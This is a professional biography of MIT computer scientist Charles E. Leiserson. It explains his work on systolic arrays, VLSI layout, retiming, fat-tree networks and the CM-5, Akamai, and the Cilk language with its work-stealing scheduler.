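# Charles E. Leiserson: a professional biography, from systolic arrays to computing after Moore's law

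## Carnegie Mellon: chip layout and systolic arrays

Charles E. Leiserson (born 1953) is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on parallel computing, the use of many processors at once on a single problem. He has worked on the wiring of chips, the networks inside supercomputers, and Cilk, a programming language for parallel machines. Students know him mostly as a co-author of the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. He started out as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in the late 1970s, when engineers could first seriously consider putting many processors on one chip.

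MIT's *School of Engineering Faculty Personnel Record* (2025), in effect his curriculum vitae, gives the following dates.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1975 | B.S., Yale University |
| 1975–1976 | Programmer, Computervision Corporation |
| 1981 | Ph.D., Carnegie Mellon University |
| 1981–1984 | Assistant professor, MIT |
| 1984–1992 | Associate professor, MIT (with tenure from 1988) |
| 1985–1994 | Corporate Fellow of Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker |
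| 1992– | Professor of Computer Science and Engineering, MIT |
| 1999–2001 | Director of System Architecture, Akamai Technologies, an internet company |
| 2006–2009 | Founder and chief technology officer of Cilk Arts, a software company |
| 2014– | Edwin Sibley Webster Professor, MIT |
| 2017–2020 | Associate director and chief operating officer of CSAIL, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory |
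| 2020– | Faculty director of the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a joint programme with the US Department of the Air Force |

Nothing seems to have changed since. In 2026 his MIT homepage still listed the Webster chair, and the Air Force programme's profile of him still gave his title as MIT Faculty Director.

### Why wires cost money

Very large scale integration (VLSI) means putting many thousands of transistors or more, with their wiring, on one chip. When Leiserson published *Area-Efficient Graph Layouts (for VLSI)* in 1980, a chip could hold about a hundred thousand components, and he estimated that this number doubled every one to two years. Moore's law is now usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

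With that many transistors, a designer can fit a group of small processors on a chip. But processors working on the same problem have to exchange data, and the wires between them take up room. In older machines, components and connections were different kinds of object with different prices, but on a chip both are patterns in the same material and compete for the same surface, so both can be measured by area. Leiserson warned that the connections can use up most of that area. Wires also take time and energy to carry signals. H. T. Kung, his doctoral adviser, argued at a conference in January 1979 that the geometry of the connections largely determines the area, time and power that an algorithm needs on a chip (Kung, 1979, *Let's Design Algorithms for VLSI Systems*).

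Leiserson and Kung designed machines whose processors exchange data only with their immediate neighbours, so that every wire is short. In his thesis, Leiserson took the wiring pattern as given and asked how small a chip could hold it.

### The systolic array

Kung and Leiserson finished a first version of their paper in April 1978 and revised it that December. *Systolic Arrays for (VLSI)* (Kung and Leiserson, 1979) proposes a regular grid of simple processors through which data move in step, with each processor doing a small calculation at every beat. Kung and Leiserson took the name from systole, the contraction of the heart that pushes blood through the body. A systolic array is built for one kind of calculation, and they meant it to work with a general-purpose computer, which runs whatever program it is given. They drew the array connected to a PDP-11, a popular small computer of the day,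 which would send it matrices and collect the results.

Almost every processor in the array performs the same operation, the inner product step:

C ← C + A × B

The processor multiplies A by B and adds the product to a running total C. It has three registers, each holding one number. At each beat it reads a new A, B and C from its input lines, updates C, and passes all three to its neighbours, with A and B unchanged. This is enough for a good deal of numerical work, because much of matrix arithmetic consists of long sums of products.

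The simplest case is multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each entry yᵢ of the result is the sum of the products aᵢⱼxⱼ along row i of the matrix. Kung and Leiserson concentrated on band matrices, which are common in scientific computing and have all their nonzero entries on a few neighbouring diagonals. The number of those diagonals is the band width, w. In their example w is 4, and the third row gives

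y₃ = a₃₁x₁ + a₃₂x₂ + a₃₃x₃ + a₃₄x₄.

The array for this job is a line of four processors. The x values enter at the left end and move one place right at each pulse. The y values start at zero, enter at the right end and move left. The matrix entries come down from above, each timed to arrive where its x and y meet. The first seven pulses go as follows, with the processors numbered from the left.

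| Pulse | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 | Processor 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | y₁ enters as 0 | |
| 1 | x₁ enters | | y₁ passes through | | |
| 2 | | y₁ gains a₁₁x₁ | | y₂ enters as 0 | |
| 3 | y₁ gains a₁₂x₂ | | y₂ gains a₂₁x₁ | | |
| 4 | | y₂ gains a₂₂x₂ | | y₃ gains a₃₁x₁ | y₁ |
| 5 | y₂ gains a₂₃x₃ | | y₃ gains a₃₂x₂ | | |
| 6 | | y₃ gains a₃₃x₃ | | y₄ gains a₄₂x₂ | y₂ |

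Each y value has collected all its terms by the time it leaves the array at the left end. Each processor handles one diagonal of the matrix (the main diagonal always passes through processor 2) and needs no information about which entry it is processing.

The first result appears after w pulses and another follows every second pulse, so an n × n matrix takes 2n + w pulses. A single processor needs O(wn) time, which grows in proportion to w times n. For n = 1,000 and w = 4, the array takes 2,004 pulses and the single processor takes about 4,000 multiply-add steps. By this count four processors are only about twice as fast as one, although the pulses include moving data in and out while the steps cover arithmetic alone. The gain is larger for wider bands. At w = 100, the array takes 2,100 pulses and the single processor takes nearly 100,000 steps.

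Four processors give only a factor of two because, as the table also shows, half of them are idle at any pulse. They are idle because the x and y values move in opposite directions. Suppose each stream ran without gaps. A y value would meet x₁ inside some processor, with x₂ one place to the left. At the next pulse y would step left and x₂ would step right, so they would swap places without ever being in the same processor. Spacing the values two pulses apart ensures that they meet inside a processor, but leaves an empty slot behind each value. Since neighbouring processors work on alternate pulses, one processor can do the work of two, and Kung and Leiserson noted that w/2 processors would therefore be enough.

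The number of processors needed depends on the width of the band, not its length, so a fixed array can process a matrix of any length as it streams through. An n × n matrix with no zeros counts as a band matrix of width 2n − 1. If that width requires more processors than the array has, the user must divide the problem into smaller pieces.

To multiply two n × n band matrices of widths w₁ and w₂, Kung and Leiserson arranged w₁w₂ processors in a diamond, with each interior processor connected to six neighbours. The two matrices and the partial sums flow through the diamond in three directions. Each entry of the product enters at the bottom as zero and leaves at the top with all its terms added. The multiplication takes 3n + min(w₁, w₂) pulses, with only one processor in three busy at a time. Some earlier designs, on square grids, kept at least one of the matrices stationary, and loading it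 took extra time and control circuits. Kung and Leiserson avoided this loading step by keeping both matrices and the sums moving.

The two were surprised that nearly the same diamond performs LU-decomposition, which factors a matrix into two triangular ones and is commonly the first step in solving a system of linear equations. The array needs one special processor at the top to compute reciprocals, and the processors along the upper edges must be turned. With n² processors, it factors a full n × n matrix in 4n pulses. They noted that the method works only for matrices that need no pivoting, the swapping of rows during elimination to avoid dividing by zero or a very small number. Pivoting requires communication across the array, which is slow when processors are connected only to their neighbours.

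The patent took much longer than the paper. According to the Google Patents entry for *Systolic array apparatuses for matrix computations*, Kung and Leiserson first applied on 11 December 1978. They abandoned that application and a second one from 1982. They filed a third in May 1983 and received the patent in January 1985.

### How small can a layout be?

Leiserson's thesis, *Area-Efficient VLSI Computation*, dates from December 1981. According to MIT's *Brief Biography of Charles E. Leiserson*, the thesis has two subjects: designing systolic systems and finding how much chip area a graph requires. A graph here is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them.

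The second subject rests on a model by Clark Thompson, also at Carnegie Mellon. The model represents a circuit as a graph, with vertices for the active parts and edges for the wires. A layout assigns each vertex to a square on a grid and each edge to a path along the grid. Wires may cross, as they can on a real chip. The area is the number of grid points that the vertices and wires occupy. Thompson used the model in his own thesis, *A Complexity Theory for VLSI* (1980), to prove limits on what any chip can do. For the Fourier transform, a basic operation of signal processing, area multiplied by the square of the running time cannot fall below a certain value, so at the limit a chip twice as fast must be four times as large.

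The same graph can take up very different amounts of area depending on how it is laid out. A complete binary tree, in which every vertex above the bottom row has two children, is usually drawn with the leaves in a row and the root at the top. Going up one level halves the number of wires but doubles their length, so every level uses the same amount of wire. With about log n levels, the total area is proportional to n log n. The H-tree, a known alternative that Leiserson used as an illustration, folds the tree into nested H shapes, and its wires double in length only every second level. The amount of wire per level therefore shrinks toward the root, and the total area is proportional to n. For a tree with a million leaves, log n is about 20, so the saving is considerable.

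Thompson proved a lower bound on the area a graph needs, based on its bisection width, the smallest number of edges one must cut to split the graph into two equal halves. A tree has a bisection width of 1, a square mesh of n vertices √n, and a hypercube (a richly connected network popular in parallel computers) n/2. A graph with bisection width b needs area of at least order b². The intuition is that a roughly straight cut no longer than about √A can divide any layout of area A into halves, and only about √A wires can cross it. The area of a hypercube therefore grows as n², so doubling the number of processors quadruples the chip's area, nearly all of which is wire.

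A small bisection width, however, does not guarantee a small layout. Leiserson's survey of the field, *VLSI Theory and Parallel Supercomputing* (1989), gives a counterexample in which two graphs that each need area of order n² are joined by a single edge. Cutting that edge separates them, but the whole still needs area of order n². Leiserson showed that a graph has a small layout if it can be divided repeatedly into smaller parts without ever cutting many edges. His divide-and-conquer method splits the graph in two, lays out each half by the same procedure, places the halves side by side, and adds just enough room to restore the cut wires. Leslie Valiant found the same result independently.

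The method lays out any binary tree, balanced or not, in area proportional to n. It lays out any planar graph, one that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, in area O(n log² n). Tom Leighton disproved Leiserson's conjecture that all planar graphs would fit in area O(n) by constructing a planar graph, the tree of meshes, and proving that it needs area of order n log n. The gap between n log n and n log² n was still open when Leiserson wrote the survey in 1989. Leighton also showed that a variant of the divide-and-conquer method comes within a factor of log² n of the best possible area on every graph.

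A related problem is that a chip package can hold far more components than it has pins to connect them to the outside. Leiserson found a way to build a complete binary tree of any size from identical chips with four pins each. Each chip holds a complete tree, which uses one pin, and a spare vertex, which uses the other three. Connecting two chips so that the spare vertex of one becomes the parent of both trees produces a tree with twice as many leaves, plus the other chip's spare vertex. This has the same structure as a single chip, so the doubling can continue indefinitely.

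The thesis won the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Doctoral Dissertation Award for 1982, and MIT Press published it the next year as *Area-efficient VLSI computation* in a series for the prizewinners. It also won the thesis prize of the Fannie and John Hertz Foundation, which had paid for part of Leiserson's doctoral study. The Hertz Foundation's *Charles Leiserson, PhD* dates that prize to 1981, but his curriculum vitae dates it to 1982.

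Leighton's tree of meshes, the graph that disproved the conjecture, became the basis of the fat-tree. Leiserson later used this network to move from special-purpose to general-purpose machines.

### Retiming

Systolic designs are fast but awkward to invent. A chip's registers hold their values between clock ticks, and in that interval signals must get through all the logic between one register and the next. The slowest path between registers therefore sets the clock period. In a systolic array, each of these paths is only one processor long, so a large array can run at the same clock rate as a small one. The drawback, as Leiserson and Saxe observed in *Optimizing Synchronous Systems* (1982), is that different processors see the same piece of data at different times, and the designer has to keep track of the timing.

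Leiserson and James Saxe, who was then at Carnegie Mellon, proposed that a designer first draw a circuit in whatever way is easiest to understand, and then move the registers around to make it fast. They called this retiming. Their standard example, in *Retiming Synchronous Circuitry* (Leiserson and Saxe, 1991), is a circuit that compares a stream of bits with a fixed pattern of four and counts the matches. It has four comparators, each with a delay of 3 time units, and three adders, each with a delay of 7. In the obvious design, the count must pass through one comparator and all three adders between clock ticks, so the clock period is 3 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 24.

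A designer can move one register from the wire leading into a group of two comparators and an adder to the wire leading out of it. The group then receives its inputs and does the same work one tick earlier, and the moved register delays the result by one tick, so the rest of the circuit behaves as before. The longest path without a register is now one comparator and two adders, and the clock period falls to 17. Further moves bring it down to 13. If the designer extends the circuit to match longer patterns, retiming can keep the period at 14 for any pattern length.

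The general rule is short. Give each element v of the circuit a whole number r(v), the number of ticks by which it is to run late (a negative number makes it early). A wire from u to v that had k registers then gets

k + r(v) − r(u).

The new circuit is valid as long as no wire has a negative number of registers. In the example, the three elements of the group have r = −1 and everything else has r = 0. Leiserson and Saxe showed that the best choice of numbers can be found by solving systems of inequalities between pairs of unknowns, which standard shortest-path algorithms do quickly. They also argued that retiming is the only way of changing the register counts that is guaranteed to preserve the circuit's behaviour whatever the elements compute.

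Retiming never changes the number of registers on a closed loop, because the terms it adds cancel around the loop. A systolic circuit needs a register on every wire, so retiming alone cannot make a circuit systolic if any loop has fewer registers than wires. Leiserson and Saxe met this problem in a circuit that reads a string letter by letter and reports at each letter whether the string so far is a palindrome. They solved it by doubling every register before retiming. The circuit then took two ticks per letter, but the length of a tick no longer depended on the length of the circuit, so it was faster overall for long strings. They proved that the same method always works when a central computer broadcasts a signal to all the processors of an otherwise systolic machine, provided that the broadcast takes the shortest routes.

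Practising engineers may have adopted retiming more widely than any other part of this early work. The Hertz Foundation calls it a basic optimisation in all major electronic-design systems, but that claim comes from a profile of Leiserson as one of its own fellows and is likely to be generous.

### Credit, and a use in AI chips

Kung's name comes first on the systolic array paper and the patent, but alphabetical order would put it there anyway. MIT's biography of Leiserson says he wrote the first paper on systolic architectures "with his advisor H.T. Kung". Harvey Mudd College's 2009 lecture slides, *Systolic Arrays and Algorithms*, credit Kung alone with first using the word "systolic" in this sense, but Kung himself cited the joint paper for it in January 1979. It seems fair to call the invention joint. The later development owes more to Kung, who went on promoting systolic machines while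 Leiserson turned to layout, as Leiserson acknowledged in 1989.

The evidence that systolic arrays are much older than Kung and Leiserson's work is thin. The Harvey Mudd College slides repeat an encyclopedia's statement that Colossus, the codebreaking machine at Bletchley Park in 1944, was the first to use them, because it ran five tests at once on data from a punched tape. Even if the description fits, it applies a later term to one machine, while Kung and Leiserson contributed a general method, with proofs of how long each calculation takes.

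Systolic arrays are now used on a large scale to run neural networks. Most of the arithmetic in these networks is matrix multiplication, which the AI chips Google designs, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), perform on systolic arrays.

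## Networks at MIT and in industry: fat-trees, the CM-5 and Akamai

### A change of mind

When Leiserson came to MIT in 1981, he favoured special-purpose parallel machines such as systolic arrays, mainly because of how much space wires take up. General-purpose machines typically used hypercubes or similar networks. Leiserson explained in 1989 that a hypercube filling an area A has room for only about √A processors. Building in three dimensions helps somewhat, since a volume V holds about V^(2/3) processors.

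The hypercube's great advantage was universality, the ability to imitate any other network of its class without running much slower. If a special network has n processors, each wired to a few others, an n-processor hypercube can imitate it by sending a message wherever that network has a wire. The hypercube delivers all the messages for one step in time proportional to log n. For a million processors log n is about 20, so no special network of that size can beat the hypercube by much. Leiserson accepted the theorem but doubted that universality was worth its cost. He argued that people buy cheap tools that do one job well, not a combined telephone, lawnmower and toothbrush.

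Leiserson then reconsidered the theorem, which compares networks with the same number of processors. Customers pay for hardware, which layout theory measures by area, and an area that holds a square mesh of a million processors holds a hypercube of only about a thousand. Each hypercube processor must then do the work of a thousand mesh processors, so the simulation runs about a thousand times slower. For area A, this slowdown grows as √A, much faster than any power of log A. Hypercubes are therefore not universal when networks are compared by area. Leiserson became an advocate of general-purpose machines once he had a network that was universal by this measure.

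### The fat-tree

Leiserson described the fat-tree network in *Fat-trees: Universal networks for hardware-efficient supercomputing*, published in October 1985. He started from Leighton's tree of meshes, put processors at the leaves and replaced the meshes with switches.

In an ordinary tree network every link has the same width, so traffic gets congested near the root. In a fat-tree, links get wider towards the root, as a real tree's branches thicken towards the trunk. Each link consists of two channels, one going up and one going down, and a channel's capacity is its number of wires. A message climbs only as far as the least common ancestor of sender and receiver, which is the lowest switch above both, and then descends. Messages between neighbours therefore use no capacity higher in the tree.

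The designer chooses how fast the channels widen. For a flat chip, Leiserson let the capacity grow by a factor of √2 at each level, so about √m wires lead out of a subtree of m processors. Sixteen processors get 4 wires, and 1,024 processors get 32. A network of n processors takes area proportional to n log² n, compared with n² for a hypercube.

Some patterns of messages are harder to deliver than others. Greenberg and Leiserson (1986), in *Randomized Routing on Fat Trees*, measured the difficulty by the load factor. Ronald Greenberg was then at MIT with Leiserson. For each channel, count the messages that must pass through it and divide by its capacity:

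load factor of a channel = load ÷ capacity

The load factor λ of the whole set of messages is the largest such ratio in the tree. Messages travel in delivery cycles. Each wire carries at most one message per cycle, and any message that fails to get through is resent in a later cycle. If 12 messages must leave a 16-processor subtree through 4 wires, the load factor there is 12/4 = 3, and delivering them takes at least 3 cycles. If all 12 start in the same group of four processors, which has only 2 wires out, the minimum rises to 6 cycles.

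The universality theorem states that a fat-tree can simulate any network of comparable area with at most a polylogarithmic slowdown, meaning one proportional to a fixed power of log n. The proof, which is mostly geometric, maps each processor of a network laid out in a square of area n to the fat-tree processor in the same position and replaces each wire with a message. A subtree with m processors then corresponds to a region with area about m and perimeter about √m. Only about √m wires can cross that perimeter, so about √m messages enter or leave the subtree, and the channel connecting it to the rest of the tree also has about √m wires. The load factor, or ratio of messages to wires, is therefore at most a constant in every channel.

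The same argument works in three dimensions, with surface area in place of perimeter. The surface area of a region grows as m^(2/3), so the capacities must grow by the cube root of 4 at each level, or fourfold every three levels.

The theorem's guarantee is limited in practice. In the simple version that Greenberg and Leiserson prove, the fat-tree can be slower than the network it imitates by a factor of up to order log² n, which is about 400 for a million processors, before any constant factors. It also needs somewhat more area. Congestion, moreover, is only one of the things that slow a machine down. Leiserson granted that a three-dimensional mesh is the best possible network if wire delay dominates, and that a hypercube looks ideal if the number of switches on the route dominates. Fat-trees do best when messages compete for scarce connections, which he thought especially likely in machines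 that make efficient use of their packaging.

### Routing messages nobody planned for

The 1985 result was also limited to off-line routing, where all the messages and switch settings can be worked out in advance. In a real computer, the processors generate messages while a program is running.

A standard routing method for hypercubes, due to Leslie Valiant, was to send every message first to a random processor and then to its destination. This spreads the traffic evenly, but it would badly slow a fat-tree. If every processor is sending a message to its next-door neighbour, the random detour needlessly sends about half the messages across the middle of the machine.

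Greenberg and Leiserson's algorithm randomizes when a message is sent but not its route. In each cycle, it sends every undelivered message with some probability p. If p is too high, messages block one another, and if it is too low, wires sit idle. The right value depends on the load factor, which the algorithm is not given, so it starts with a small guess for the load factor and raises it when messages remain undelivered. For each guess, it repeatedly runs enough cycles to halve the remaining load factor with high probability, then doubles p.

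With probability at least 1 − O(1/n), the algorithm delivers everything in

O(λ + log n · log log n)

cycles. The best earlier bound, even with all the messages known in advance, was O(λ log n). For a million processors and a load factor of 1,000, the new expression comes to about 1,090 and the old one to about 20,000, leaving out the constants. Since λ is itself a lower bound, no algorithm can improve much on this when the load is heavy. The result also made the universality theorem relevant to a working computer, because the fat-tree no longer needed a schedule drawn up in advance.

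### Building the CM-5

Leiserson developed the fat-tree at MIT, according to MIT's biography of him. People often credit the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines with inventing it, an understandable mistake because he became a Corporate Fellow there in the same year that he published the idea. The company only began work on its CM-5 in late 1987, and it chose a fat-tree for the machine by January 1988, after running simulations.

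*The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (Leiserson, Abuhamdeh and colleagues, 1992) described the result. A CM-5 had between 32 and 16,384 processing nodes, each with a standard SPARC microprocessor, 32 megabytes of memory and a unit for fast arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The largest version would have filled a space 30 metres square. Three networks connected the machine's parts.

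The data network only carried messages from one node to another. It was a fat-tree with four branches at each switching point, which the designers chose because of practical limits such as the number of pins on a chip and the length of cables. They built each switching point from a group of small, identical router chips, rather than using large switches at the upper levels. Each chip had four links down and either two or four links up. To send a message up, a chip picked a link at random from those not blocked by other messages. Once the message had climbed as high as it needed to, it had only one path down.

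The CM-5 chose routes at random, which the 1986 algorithm did not do, and it stored blocked messages in the chips until their path was clear. The random routes did no harm, because each message still climbed only as high in the tree as it needed to.

The CM-5's capacities also departed from the theory. Each link carried 20 megabytes per second in each direction, and each node had two links. Chips in the first two levels used two upward links, and those above used four. The table compares the bandwidth leaving a CM-5 subtree with what the two universality rules would give, all starting from 40 megabytes per second for a single node.

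| Nodes in subtree | CM-5 (MB/s) | Area rule, √m (MB/s) | Volume rule, m^(2/3) (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 101 |
| 16 | 160 | 160 | 254 |
| 64 | 640 | 320 | 640 |
| 256 | 2,560 | 640 | 1,613 |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 1,280 | 4,064 |

The machine's bandwidth follows the area rule for only two levels. From 16 nodes upward, it grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so large machines had much more capacity near the root than either rule requires. Leiserson probably would not have seen this as contradicting the theory. He had argued in 1989 that real wiring and packaging follow no formula, and that an engineer can fit a fat-tree's channels to whatever bandwidth is affordable, which is difficult with a mesh or a hypercube.

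In use, each node could send more than 4 megabytes per second when every node wrote to a random partner, and about 15 megabytes per second when nodes wrote to their neighbours in a grid. A message took 3 to 7 microseconds. Programmers could estimate the time for a communication step by dividing the load on each branch by its bandwidth and taking the largest result, which is the load factor.

The control network coordinated the nodes. In the company's previous machine, the CM-2, every processor received the same instruction at once, and those that didn't need it sat idle. Each CM-5 node ran its own copy of the program, so the nodes had to be synchronized. The control network, a plain binary tree, could broadcast to all nodes, hold each one at a barrier until the rest had arrived, and combine numbers as they moved up the tree. It could also compute running totals. For example, if eight nodes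 hold 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 6, 5 and 8, they receive 0, 3, 5, 5, 9, 11, 17 and 22, each the sum of the numbers before it. To detect when all messages had arrived, it repeatedly subtracted the number that had left the data network from the number that had entered, until the result was zero.

The diagnostic network, which users never saw, tested the hardware. Testing tens of thousands of chips one after another would have taken far too long, so a technician could select a group by its position in the tree and test its members in parallel. Engineers could then cut a broken part out of the system while the rest kept running. A single failed chip or link in the data network disabled at most 6 percent of the network or one node in 64.

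Several people could also share a machine by taking turns, so the designers had to handle messages still in transit when a user's turn ended. Discarding them would lose work, and waiting for them might take forever. Instead, the router chips had an "all-fall-down" mode that dropped every message to a nearby node in a fixed pattern. The system saved these messages with the user's other data and sent them on when that user's next turn came.

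### Credit for the machine, and its fate

MIT's biography credits Leiserson with designing the CM-5's network architecture and leading its implementation. That is his own account, but the 1992 paper gives it some support because it lists him first and the other twelve authors alphabetically. The work was still a team effort, and his co-authors included Daniel Hillis, the company's co-founder, and Bradley Kuszmaul, then a graduate student at MIT. The acknowledgements name Rolf-Dieter Fiebrich as the project's manager and thank Dave Patterson for encouraging the team to revive its plan for a separate control network.

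Thinking Machines announced the CM-5 in October 1991. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, a 1,024-processor CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory topped the first TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, with 59.7 billion arithmetic operations per second on the Linpack benchmark, and Thinking Machines had built five of the top ten. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* shows the same machine in second place in November 1993. The entry also gives its interconnect as "Hypercube, tree", which must be an error, since Leiserson and his co-authors state that none of the CM-5's three networks was a hypercube.

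Despite its success in the ranking, Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994 and stopped making computers. It continued as a software business, which Oracle bought in 1999. The network design has outlasted the company. In 2023, SPAA, the ACM's symposium on parallel algorithms and architectures, gave its first Test-of-Time Award to the CM-5 paper and all thirteen authors.

### What today's fat-trees owe to Leiserson

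Many data centres and AI clusters now run on networks that their builders call fat-trees. Most of these are also Clos networks, named after Charles Clos of Bell Labs, who showed in 1953 how to build a large telephone exchange from small switches. A common version has three levels of switches, each with k ports. Switches in the lower two levels use half their ports for downward links and half for upward links, while those at the top use all their ports for downward links. This network connects k³/4 computers at full speed, or 65,536 with 64-port switches.

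All the cables in such a network are the same width. The network looks like a tree when one treats each group of switches as a single switching point, as the CM-5's designers did with their router chips, and the bundles of cables between groups widen toward the root.

The way of wiring small switches together is older than Leiserson's work, so these networks are not all his invention. He saw the network as a tree whose capacities a designer can choose level by level, and proved what such a tree can do. Full-speed versions do not make the savings his theorem allows. They keep the same total bandwidth at every level, as the upper levels of the CM-5 do, and so use more cable than the area or volume rule calls for. Operators who save money by fitting fewer links at the top, on the assumption that much of the traffic stays local, are closer to his 1985 argument.

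### Akamai, 1999–2001

Leiserson's next long spell in industry was with Akamai Technologies, a company founded by fellow theorists. Leighton and his graduate student Danny Lewin had formed it out of their work at MIT, according to MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL’s Tom Leighton receives Marconi Prize, top prize in communications technology*.

Akamai runs a content delivery network, a large set of servers around the world holding copies of other companies' web pages, pictures and video. *Content delivery network service provider (CDNSP)-managed content delivery network (CDN)* (Weller and Leiserson, 2008) outlines how Akamai's service worked at the time. A website changed the addresses of its pictures so that they pointed to Akamai. When a reader's browser looked up such an address, Akamai's name servers used a map of current internet conditions to pick a good region for that reader, and then picked a server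 there that was not overloaded and probably had the file. If the server did not have the file, it fetched it from another server or from the original site.

Besides Director of System Architecture, Leiserson held the titles Director of Research and Network Architect at Akamai, according to MIT's biography. Neither the biography nor MIT's personnel record describes what he did in these posts. The best evidence of his work there is a pair of patents with Timothy Weller, which stem from an April 2001 application and were granted in 2006 and 2008. Akamai obtained two more patents from the same application, the last in 2012.

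The patents concern a business arrangement more than an algorithm. Many telephone and internet companies wanted to sell content delivery but could not afford to build a network for it. Akamai would use some of its existing servers to run a private network for such a company, under the company's brand. When the private network filled up, the excess traffic would go to Akamai's worldwide network. The 2012 patent, Akamai's *Content delivery network service provider (CDNSP)-managed content delivery network (CDN)*, claims an exchange on which these companies could trade spare capacity. The methods for assigning readers to regions, which are closer to Leiserson's research, are explicitly not part of the invention.

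His curriculum vitae also lists the 2018 SIGCOMM Networking Systems Award for the Akamai network. ACM SIGCOMM gives the award to an institution or to individuals for a system that has had a significant impact on computer networking, so it is good evidence of Akamai's importance but little evidence of how much Leiserson contributed to the system. It seems safe to credit him with a senior technical post and a share in the patents, but not with the request-routing that the company became known for.

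Leiserson's longer connection to Akamai was through Robert Blumofe, a former doctoral student who had worked with him on scheduling parallel programs. Blumofe was executive vice president in charge of the company's Platform Division by June 2014, when Akamai (2014) announced that he and Leiserson would share the ACM's Paris Kanellakis award.

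## Cilk and cache-oblivious algorithms

Blumofe's research with Leiserson was about how to divide work among the processors of a parallel computer. On a machine such as the CM-5, the programmer usually had to decide which processor would do which part of a job. This is manageable when the job divides into equal pieces, but when nobody can predict how long each piece will take, as in a search through chess positions, some processors finish early and then wait for the rest.

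Leiserson's group at MIT developed Cilk (pronounced "silk"), an extension of the C language, in the mid-1990s. The programmer marks what may run in parallel, and the runtime system, software that operates while the program runs, decides which processor runs each part and handles the communication. The first version was clumsy because programmers had to specify where each result should go next. By the fifth version, Cilk-5, most programs needed only three new keywords.

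### Spawn and sync

The usual teaching example computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it:

```
cilk int fib(int n)
{
    int a, b;
    if (n < 2) return n;
    a = spawn fib(n - 1);
    b = spawn fib(n - 2);
    sync;
    return a + b;
}
```

The keyword `spawn` before a call lets the caller continue without waiting for the result. At `sync`, the function waits until every call it has spawned has returned. Without `sync`, it might add `a` and `b` before they had their values. The keyword `cilk` marks a function that can be spawned.

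Anyone who deletes the three keywords is left with an ordinary C program that gives the same answer. Leiserson (2007), in *Multithreaded Programming in Cilk*, called this the serial elision. The code also never mentions the number of processors, so the same program can run on one or on a hundred. (It is a very slow way to compute Fibonacci numbers, but it makes a good test of spawning because it does almost nothing else.)

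### Work and span

Two numbers largely determine how fast such a program can run. The work, T₁, is its running time on one processor. The span, T∞, is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence, so it is the running time with unlimited processors. The early Cilk papers call the span the critical-path length.

Computing fib(4) takes nine calls, and the longest chain is fib(4), fib(3), fib(2), fib(1). If each call counts as one step and the additions are free, the work (T₁) is 9 and the span (T∞) is 4, so no machine can be more than 9/4 = 2.25 times as fast as a single processor. This ratio, T₁/T∞, is the program's parallelism. It grows quickly with the size of the problem, reaching about 1,100 for fib(20).

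With P processors, the running time T_P cannot be less than T₁/P or less than T∞. A greedy scheduler, one that never leaves a processor idle while a step is ready to run, comes close to these limits:

T_P ≤ T₁/P + T∞

The proof splits the running time into periods when all the processors are busy and periods when some are idle. They can all be busy for at most T₁/P in total, because by then they have done all the work. When some are idle, every step that is ready must already be running, so the longest remaining chain of steps is getting shorter. That can go on for at most T∞ in total.

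Suppose the work is 1,000 seconds and the span is 1 second. With 100 processors, a greedy schedule takes at most 10 + 1 = 11 seconds, and no schedule can take less than 10. With 1,000 processors, the upper bound is 2 seconds. With 10,000, it falls only to 1.1 seconds, because the span is still 1 second.

### Work stealing

A greedy scheduler must keep track of which steps are ready anywhere in the machine. If the processors shared one list, they would soon have to wait their turn to use it. In work stealing, each processor keeps its own list, and tasks move only when an idle processor takes waiting ones from another processor chosen at random.

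Leiserson did not invent the idea. Blumofe and Leiserson, in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, traced it back at least to F. Warren Burton and Ronan Sleep in 1981 and Robert Halstead in 1984. What they added, first at a conference in 1994 and then in a full paper in 1999, was a proof that it works well for programs whose tasks depend on one another. The expected running time is

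T₁/P + O(T∞),

which is the greedy bound except for a constant factor on the span. The proof comes down to counting how processors spend their time. They are either doing the program's work, which adds up to T₁, or trying to steal. About P random attempts are usually enough to find the processor holding the next step of the longest chain, so the expected number of attempts is proportional to P × T∞. Dividing the total by P gives the bound.

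Blumofe and Leiserson also bounded memory use. A program that needs S₁ memory on one processor needs at most S₁ × P on P processors, so one that uses 10 megabytes on one processor uses at most 1 gigabyte on 100. A scheduler that started every spawned call immediately would have no such bound, and a large Fibonacci computation could fill the memory with unfinished calls.

Both results require each task to return values only to the task that spawned it, as with `spawn` and `sync`. Blumofe and Leiserson shared the 2013 Kanellakis Award, which recognized their "contributions to robust parallel and distributed computing", according to MIT's biography.

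Here is how one steal works in Cilk-5, with processor A computing fib(4) and processor B idle:

1. At the first `spawn` in fib(4), A saves its place and the value of n in a record called a frame. It puts the frame at the tail of its queue and calls fib(3). It does the same in fib(3) and fib(2). A is now running fib(1), and its queue holds fib(4), fib(3) and fib(2), oldest first.
2. B picks A at random and locks A's queue against other thieves.
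3. B takes the oldest frame, fib(4), from the head of the queue and releases the lock.
4. B resumes fib(4) just after the first `spawn`, so it goes on to spawn and run the second call, fib(2).
5. A keeps working from the tail of its own queue. When it finishes fib(3) it finds that the frame for fib(4) has gone, so it hands its result to the runtime system and looks for something to steal.
6. At the `sync`, fib(4) continues if the result of fib(3) has arrived. Otherwise it waits, and B looks for other work.

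The oldest frame usually represents the largest piece of unfinished work, so a successful thief stays busy for a while. The owner and the thief also use opposite ends of the queue, so they can conflict only over the last remaining frame.

### What a spawn costs

A good bound is of little use if spawning is so slow that a parallel program runs slower than plain C. *The Implementation of the Cilk-5 Multithreaded Language* (Frigo, Leiserson and Randall, 1998) addressed this with the work-first principle, which keeps overhead out of the work even if that adds to the span. In the example with 100 processors, doubling the work adds 10 seconds to the bound, while doubling the span adds only 1 second.

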